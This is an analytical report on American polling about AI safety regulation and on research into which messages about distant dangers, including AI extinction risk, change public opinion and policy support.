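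Sponsorship can't explain the overall pattern, though. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to strengthen American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious reason to want an 80 to 9 result for safety rules. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News polls, which show margins similar to those in the AI Policy Institute's polls.

### Party differences over China

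Republicans and Democrats differ more over the value of an American lead in AI than over safety rules. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) even found slightly more support for compulsory testing among Republicans than among Democrats. The survey came from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which explains policies to people before asking about them. The table compares the parties across several surveys.

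| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require tests before AI programs can make important decisions about people | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 84% |
| Put protecting the public before innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% |
| Keep safety and data-security rules even if development slows | Vigers and Lall | 88% | 79% |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% |
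| Preserving the American lead over China is a worthwhile goal | Change Research | 53% | 80% |

A question that asks people to trade safety for the lead in AI therefore puts more pressure on Republicans, because they value the lead more. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than Democrats or independents, though more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even if it might benefit China. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats wanted to limit rapid development before China was mentioned. When asked whether Chinese leadership was a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home, 47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats agreed.

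The same fear of a rival can also be a reason to regulate, and it can make Republicans more favourable to some rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing of the most capable models for national-security risks.

Party leaders may also be influencing their supporters. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) found that Trump voters were more likely than Democrats to support slowing AI research. In the firm's poll for Politico a year later, 58% of people who had voted for the Democrat Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Between the two polls, Trump repeatedly argued against slowing down. This may have changed his supporters' views, but Democrats had also become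 more worried about AI, and the first poll asked about slowing research while the second asked about pausing development. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people about the same policy and telling a random half that Trump opposes it.

An agreement with China would remove much of the conflict, since neither country would fall behind by slowing down. But the voters who worry most about China are the least likely to trust one. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The Fox News poll of May 2026 found voters almost evenly divided over whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, with about six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans wanting the United States to act alone. In the conjoint experiment, Americans showed no clear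 preference between national and international rules, while people in China preferred national ones.

### Whether support would survive a named cost

Supporters of AI rules can reasonably say that voters already side with them, since safety has won by a wide margin in polls with different sponsors and question formats, usually among Republicans as well as Democrats. Opponents can reply that these questions make safety easy to choose because they leave out what voters might have to give up. A voter who accepts "slower" development has not agreed to lose a job or pay a higher bill, and doesn't know whether the delay would last a month or ten years. Public First noticed something similar in 2025, when Americans supported a wide range of AI policies in the abstract but were less enthusiastic about introducing specific ones immediately.

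The Program for Public Consultation came closest to testing whether counter-arguments weaken support. In August 2025 it asked 1,202 adults about a proposal to test AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Respondents rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against. The argument that testing would slow development, hurt innovation and raise consumer prices convinced 60% at least somewhat. The most persuasive objection, that federal officials would gain too much power and could build their own biases into the tests, convinced 69%.

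After reading all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, so at least 39% of the sample supported testing even though they found the argument about costs and innovation convincing. But more people, between 77% and 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing, and both sides got equal space. The survey didn't measure support for the proposal beforehand, so it can't show how many people changed their minds. The proposal also dealt with familiar harms such as unfair loan decisions, rather than catastrophic AI risk, and the argument about prices included no figure.

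On this evidence, support for caution does not collapse when caution means slower development, but it appears to fall to between a modest majority and an even split when caution means losing the lead to China. No poll in the table specified how many jobs a safety rule would eliminate or how much money it would cost, so there is little basis for either side's claims about the economic losses that matter most in local politics.

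A survey experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would describe one specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, and randomly vary its stated drawback. One group would read of no drawback, and others would read that the rule would eliminate 5,000 jobs in their state, add $100 a year to household bills or let China catch up within a year. They would also need to vary the benefit, for example by telling some people that the rule would halve a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe and others that it would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when support is near 50%. Testing five versions would take about 7,850 people, roughly half as many as took part in the conjoint experiment.

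If support for an AI rule fell below half at prices that opponents could defend with evidence, the sceptics would be right. If it fell slowly as the price rose, lawmakers who cite voters' economic worries would be misreading those voters. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment on a flood-control dam gives some reason to expect a slow decline, because a much higher price reduced support only slightly. But those respondents knew how much damage the dam would prevent, and nobody can give an equally reliable figure for an AI rule.

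Voters can also have a real preference that is too weak to affect an election. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Yet in the Republican firm Cygnal's polling after the midterms, AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes. An experiment could test this by asking people to choose between imaginary candidates who differ at random in party, cost-of-living plans and position on AI safety. The result would show legislators how many votes a candidate gains or loses by backing a safety rule.

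## What has changed judgments about other distant or unlikely dangers

Campaigners for stricter AI rules, like others before them, have found that the public agrees with them but rarely votes on the issue. Governments, charities and researchers have spent decades trying to make people take floods, car crashes, nuclear war and climate change more seriously. They have often raised concern, but they have had less success raising support for particular policies, and laws are even harder to trace to their efforts.

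### Making the danger feel closer

If people neglect a danger because it seems remote, making it feel near should help. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested this idea against ten others in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person spent a few minutes on one of the 11 messages or exercises, all proposed by behavioural scientists, or read a passage of literature instead, and then everyone answered the same questions.

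One approach made climate change feel closer in time, place and social terms. Another asked people to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing to limit climate change. A third used gloomy messages about its consequences. Afterwards, people rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page.

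| What the researchers measured | Most effective approach | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Gloomy messages | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No gain, and several approaches reduced planting |

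The gains in belief and policy support were small, partly because both were high to begin with, at about 86 and 72 points. Most approaches raised policy support only among people who already believed in climate change, but the letter raised it among almost everyone. The gloomy messages were best at getting people to share information, but they seemed to reduce policy support among people with low or moderate belief. A campaign that judged its messages by how widely people shared them could choose one that loses support among the people it most needs to persuade.

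The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience before they reached the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the 11 increased planting, although some still reduced it. They also suggest that messages about the scale of climate change may have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

Later researchers tried to make the letter more personal and easier to produce. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents two descriptions of life in 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Some parents read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child, with details such as the child's name and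 age.

Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but neither raised support for the climate policies. On a seven-point scale, support changed by an estimated −0.01 points with the stranger's letters and −0.05 with the child's, and the data were hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 0.2 points. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the letters did not clearly change how many did. One possible reason is that the letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's and 0.30 for the child's. Parents may have cared more about the future but also become more doubtful that anyone could improve it.

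Powdthavee and colleagues counted only parents who opened both descriptions, which weakens the comparison. That left 659 parents in the group that read the report, but only 515 and 480 in the groups that read letters. The parents who got through both letters may have been more patient or more interested than those who read the report. This could have biased the results in either direction, so the study can't rule out a small effect. Writing a letter may also change people's views more than reading one does.

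In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan built an AI system that asks people about their lives, invents the beginning of an event that affects them, and suggests phrases as they continue the story. People wrote for six or seven minutes. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to government grants for training scientists and doctors. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day.

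The researchers compared each story with two alternatives. Some people read an expert-written account related to the topic, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the results in standard deviations.

| Topic | Compared with | Increase in closeness | Increase in support on policy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading about a girl cured of cancer | 0.36 | 0.16 |
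| Science funding | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Reading about a satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The system made the two dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy opinions far more for satellites than for science funding. Closeness therefore can't be all that matters, which fits van Valkengoed and colleagues' finding that people who see climate change as near don't reliably do more about it. The policy questions also differed between the experiments. The satellite questions included whether people would vote against a candidate who cut cybersecurity funding, and the system raised scores on that group of questions by 0.41 standard deviations compared with reading and by 0.56 compared with irrelevant writing.

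Ashkinaze and colleagues think opinions on satellites moved more than opinions on science funding because people had hardly formed any about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's answers about it depended more on their political ideology. The system did raise support for science funding among people who said they knew little about it, by 0.32 compared with reading and 0.21 compared with irrelevant writing, but the effect was close to zero among those who knew more. AI probably lies between the two topics. It is constantly in the news and liberals have become more worried about it than conservatives, but about half of Americans agree with neither party on AI policy.

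In the satellite experiment, 29 of the participants' 78 substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, some people became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they lost sight of government funding. A story about an AI takeover could easily have both faults.

Each experiment measured opinions straight after the task, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The design also can't separate the effects of the personal details, the opening scene and the act of writing. Personal details don't always help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), a later comparison of climate strategies, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote the method.

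### Stating the odds over a longer period

An unlikely danger can seem less remote when people consider it over a longer period. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a typical 30-year American mortgage. Both figures describe the same risk, but *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand* explains that people often ignore the yearly one because it falls below the level at which they start to worry.

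An earlier experiment shows how much people's willingness to protect themselves depends on the odds. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a farming game in which players could insure against several disasters for about $500 each. One disaster had a 25% chance of costing $1,980, and another had a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, enough to lose the farm. The average loss was $495 in both cases, yet 73% of players insured against the small, likely loss and only 33% against the ruinous, unlikely one. A careful farmer would usually do the opposite. The result suggests that telling people how terrible an outcome would be does little if they think it won't happen.

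The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes online experiments in which people could pay a small premium for flood insurance or risk a much larger loss. People who saw the chance of a flood over many years bought insurance more often than those who saw the yearly chance. This difference lasted over repeated rounds, even though repeated experience often outweighs a written warning.

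The method has limits. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance over ten years is only about 1%, which may be too low to change behaviour. The researchers suggest that insurers could use 200 years, which gives about 18%, though few homeowners plan that far ahead. In the experiments, people also paid less attention to the size of the probability when it covered a very long period.

Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to seat belts, which very few American drivers wore in the 1970s. They estimated that a car trip had a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing someone and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, those chances rise to about 1 in 100 and 1 in 3. They gave one group of volunteers the odds for a single trip and another group the odds for a lifetime.

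Of the people who saw the lifetime odds, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often, while 10% of those who saw the single-trip odds expected their use to change. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group. This is a rare case in which the wording of a probability affected support for a law as well as people's own plans. However, only 79 people took part, so the true difference in support for the law could be from about 4 to 44 points. Each group also read an argument that matched its figures, one calling seat belts unnecessary and the other calling them important, and these arguments may explain much of the difference between the groups.

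The US road safety agency then paid for a larger trial. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) divided 285 people into eight groups. Some saw or heard advertisements warning that one in three Americans would be seriously injured in a car over a lifetime of driving. Others saw a film about drunk driving or an ordinary seat-belt advertisement, and one group saw nothing.

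A month later, 31% of the people who had received the fullest version of the lifetime message said they wore seat belts more often, compared with 6% of those who had seen nothing. But 14% of the people who had seen the drunk-driving film also said so, although it didn't mention seat belts. The researchers also observed actual seat belt use, which rose sharply during the study, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had affected people's behaviour. Participants may buckle up simply because they know that researchers are interested in road safety.

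Restating the odds over a longer period would probably help less with catastrophic AI risk, because forecasters already give most of their estimates for long periods. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04% a year, which sounds much less alarming. A longer period also can't help with people who already think extinction is likely, and most of them don't vote on AI either.

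Stating a risk over a longer period might have more effect on politicians, who tend to think in terms of office. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only about a 4% chance of striking during a four-year term, so a governor who wants to avoid blame could reasonably ignore it. A young voter in the same state faces a 39% chance of seeing it within 50 years. But telling the governor the 50-year figure would not remove the incentive to focus on the next election.

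### Joining fear to a remedy

Many public health campaigns try to frighten people. Psychologists call this a fear appeal and disagree about whether it works. Opponents argue that frightened people become defensive and stop listening, while supporters point to studies in which people changed their minds. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) traces the debate back to at least the 1960s.

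In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the conflicting results. In this model, people who face a threat also judge whether they can do anything about it. If they believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out, they try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) describes this distinction in its review of the research.

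*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested the model by pooling 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect of d = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 without that assurance. At those sizes, about 67% of people who received the message with the assurance would score above the comparison group's average, as would about 58% of those who received it without. In one of the pooled studies, on antismoking messages, the threat had no effect without the assurance (d = −0.01) and a large effect with it (d = 0.81).

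The results support the model's prediction that offering a remedy helps, but not its stronger prediction that frightening people without offering one backfires. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they asked people to do something once (0.43) than when they asked for a lasting change of habit (0.21). That could be encouraging for political campaigns, since voting for a ballot measure is a single act.

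Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested some predictions of terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why warnings of extinction fail. Messages that mentioned death were not reliably less effective than messages that did not, though their average effect on the day people received them was smaller (0.16 compared with 0.34). The tests concerned particular predictions about self-esteem and delay, so they don't show whether a warning that everyone will die makes people look away. They are evidence against the claim that mentioning death makes a message useless.

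Most of this evidence comes from health campaigns, and much of it concerns what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Only 13 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24.

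Someone who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but nobody can personally prevent an AI catastrophe. A voter has to believe that a law would make AI safer, that politicians would pass it and that one more vote would help. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment on disaster spending suggests that the first belief can change without anyone being frightened. Respondents shifted money towards preparedness after reading that preparedness greatly reduces damage. But the money was imaginary, so they had no reason to doubt that the government would spend it as they asked.

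### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about people in Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence before and after a nuclear war. Few attempts to make a danger vivid have reached so many people at once. Researchers could not choose at random who watched it, so they interviewed people before and after the broadcast. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because viewers may have already differed from other people, and widespread news coverage of the film also influenced people who never saw it.

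William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University found that opinions on nuclear policy had hardly moved, a result they called "unexpected". The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people twice and found that the film and the publicity around it had more effect on how much people thought about nuclear war than on which policies they wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues are therefore right that the film drew great attention to nuclear war, but the film is much weaker evidence that a vivid story can win support for a policy.

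One reason may be that a nuclear freeze already had most of the support it could win. In November 1982, a year before the broadcast, voters in eight of nine states had approved measures calling for one. Another is that the film offered no remedy, so people who disagreed about nuclear weapons could each find support for their views in it. Supporters of a freeze saw a reason to stop building weapons. President Ronald Reagan, who watched the film before the public did, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

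Fear of AI can also lead people to support opposite policies. After watching a frightening film about a superintelligent machine, someone might want a pause in AI development, or might want the United States to build such a machine before China does.

### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments acting together against a danger that was still mostly a forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. Nobody could see the damage, most of the deaths would come decades later, and the companies that made CFCs disputed the science.

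CFC spray cans had cheap, obvious substitutes, including other propellants, pumps and roll-on deodorants. American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in them. Companies had no ready substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, and DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

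In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen drastically each spring. This seasonal loss became known as the ozone hole. The following year DuPont and the American industry's lobbying group supported international limits on CFCs. DuPont said that it could supply substitutes within about five years, but that they would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The prospect of regulation made the substitutes worth developing. They were not on the market when the industry changed its position, although accounts of the Montreal Protocol often credit cheap substitutes.

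In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily gain business by refusing to sign. Governments later strengthened the treaty into an almost complete ban on CFCs.

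The Montreal Protocol's estimated benefits to the United States were unusually large compared with its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion at the same cost. So even Americans who feared losing business to foreign competitors could see that the country would gain far more than it spent.

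AI differs from CFCs in ways that make the same outcome less likely. The agency estimated how many cancer deaths a limit on CFCs would prevent, but forecasters can't make a similar estimate for an AI rule. No substitute gives companies the benefits of the most powerful AI systems without their risks. Companies also compete over how powerful their systems are, whereas few customers cared which gas their refrigerators used. But the history of DuPont's research suggests that a rule can come before the technology that makes it affordable. If one AI company developed a reliable way to keep its systems under control, it could gain from a law that required its rivals to do the same.

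### What moved legislators

None of the experiments on distance, probability or fear tested legislators, so evidence of any effect on lawmaking has to come from history. There is little sign that *The Day After* had one. The House of Representatives had passed a resolution calling for a nuclear freeze in May 1983, six months before the broadcast, and the Senate had rejected a similar proposal that October. The Senate did not reverse its decision after the film. Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, but so much had changed by then, including the Soviet leader, that historians can't isolate the film's contribution.

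Legislators' first strong reaction on seat belts went against safety. In the early 1970s the government required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Schwalm and Slovic describe how the device annoyed drivers, and Congress abolished the requirement. Most drivers never had the kind of accident seat belts protect against, but the device inconvenienced them every time they got into the car.

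Seat-belt laws spread only after the incentives changed. In July 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered car makers to install air bags or automatic seat belts unless states containing two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by 1989. The laws would cost car makers much less, so they paid for a campaign to get them through state legislatures. New York passed the first one that month, and most states had followed by 1990. Seat-belt use among drivers rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 42% in 1987, a far bigger change than any advertisement had produced.

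Public opinion may have made these laws easier to pass, and lifetime odds did raise support in the small seat-belt experiment. But the public had favoured seat belts for years without much effect, and legislators acted when the car industry wanted them to. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, when the main producers of CFCs already supported it. American companies had another reason to support the treaty. Environmental groups had sued to force the government to regulate CFCs at home, and domestic rules would not have bound foreign producers as the treaty would.

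## Which messages have changed views of AI risk

The evidence on seat belts, floods and the ozone layer can only suggest what might work for AI. Researchers have also tested messages about AI itself, mostly on members of the public, and campaigners cite the results when they argue over whether to mention human extinction. Some tests measure which message people find most compelling and others measure whether a message changed their minds, but neither kind shows that people will act.

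### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues blame psychological barriers for the weak response to warnings of extinction. To find out what might work better, they tested 18 short messages in a survey of 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction and similarly permanent disasters).

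They used a method called best-worst scaling. Each question shows a few messages, chosen at random, and asks the respondent to pick the most and the least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. One question might look like this, although the messages here are made up:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling |
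|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job before you can retrain | ✓ | |
| Chatbots are becoming our children's closest friends | | |
| Terrorists could use AI to build a biological weapon | | |
| AI could escape our control and wipe out humanity | | ✓ |

This respondent has ranked jobs first and extinction last of the four messages. Those two ticks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the two middle messages unknown.

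Each person answered 15 questions with four messages in each, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple score for a message is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,200 "most" picks and 700 "least" picks would score (1,200 − 700) / 3,500, or about 0.14. A message with equal numbers of each would score zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

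The method can only rank messages against each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would persuade people who read them alone. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, so they can't show that any message changed anyone's mind. They also chose the themes and messages themselves, and they openly want to mobilise the public.

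One mental health message was written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from about zero to well below zero.

Messages about attacks with weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help beat those on inequality and mental health, which affect people now, so the results don't divide neatly into near and distant harms. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may resist the idea of AI destroying humanity more than the idea of a human using AI to kill large numbers of people.

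The ranking also depends on which harms are on the list. None of the six themes concerned the environment, which came first in a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, reports the results. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index that gave environmental harms a score of 100, job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

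A score of 14 on this index means that extinction moved people much less than environmental harm did, not that 14% of people were willing to act. The lab designed the research to give campaigners evidence they could use immediately, according to its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It also planned to measure real actions such as signing a petition, which test mobilisation better than asking people to choose between slogans.

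Jobs led the American ranking but came well behind the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem with economic messages, which can discourage political action. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, who were mostly pessimistic about AI's effect on work and wanted governments to intervene. They then tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved people's policy views in the intended directions but made them less likely to take part in Change.org petitions, and reduced support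 for the most extreme ones. The partisan tone, rather than the subject of jobs, may have put people off, but a campaign that judged its messages by opinion alone would have missed the loss of signatures.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in total.

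The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. All three included American participants, and the May experiment also included British ones. Some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

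The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
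| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
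| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though usually by too little to rule out chance. The seventh fell in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact, as critics had feared. This did not recur in the larger June experiment.

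Reading about extinction did not change which dangers people took most seriously. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of each, if it happened, about the same. The Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey also rated the end of humanity about as bad as a much more ordinary harm. Such warnings seem to make catastrophe more believable without making it seem exceptionally bad.

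Some people have drawn broader conclusions from this experiment than it can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Gilardi was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public discussion should not be "either-or". The experiment tested whether individuals can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that distraction could still happen in institutions like these.

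The evidence on institutions is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown alongside the discussion of extinction. For example, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills amid the debate over SB 1047, in the month before he vetoed that bill.

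### Fear, hope and a remedy

People who want to warn others about AI can usually say more than fits in a headline. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk), by Johanna Roniger, reports an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or if it escaped control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed article moved from fear to hope.

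The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. It also cut the share giving the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. Its effect would probably have been larger if readers had found it as credible as the other articles.

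Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were too small to be statistically significant. The frightening article raised support the most for another proposal, a six-month pause in some AI development.

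The hopeful article's small lead on regulation probably didn't come from making readers hopeful, because people who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation. Roniger attributes at least part of the lead to readers finding the article more credible and being more convinced that regulation would work. This fits research on health campaigns, where frightening messages work better when they also assure people that the remedy is effective. By that reasoning, the mixed article, which combined fear with hope, should have done best, but it did not come first on any of these measures.

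Roniger warns against basing firm recommendations on this study alone. She wrote only one article for each emotion, so something else about an article, such as a striking example, could explain its effect. She also says she tested too many things without strong hypotheses. In her study, Republicans saw more risk in AI than other participants did but were less supportive of regulating it, so making them more afraid might not increase their support.

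In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These self-reports are much weaker evidence than Roniger's comparison between groups, because people may misjudge how much their views have changed.

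### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 seems to have produced a much larger change. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

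Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people before and after a public event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

People chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, and 61% picked the same range both times. The median is the answer of the middle person, here the 45th of 89, so it can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The average, which counts everyone's answer, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

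The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show a trend, though Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counter-arguments more useful. One counter-argument was that current AI systems learn from human writing, which might make them better at understanding human values.

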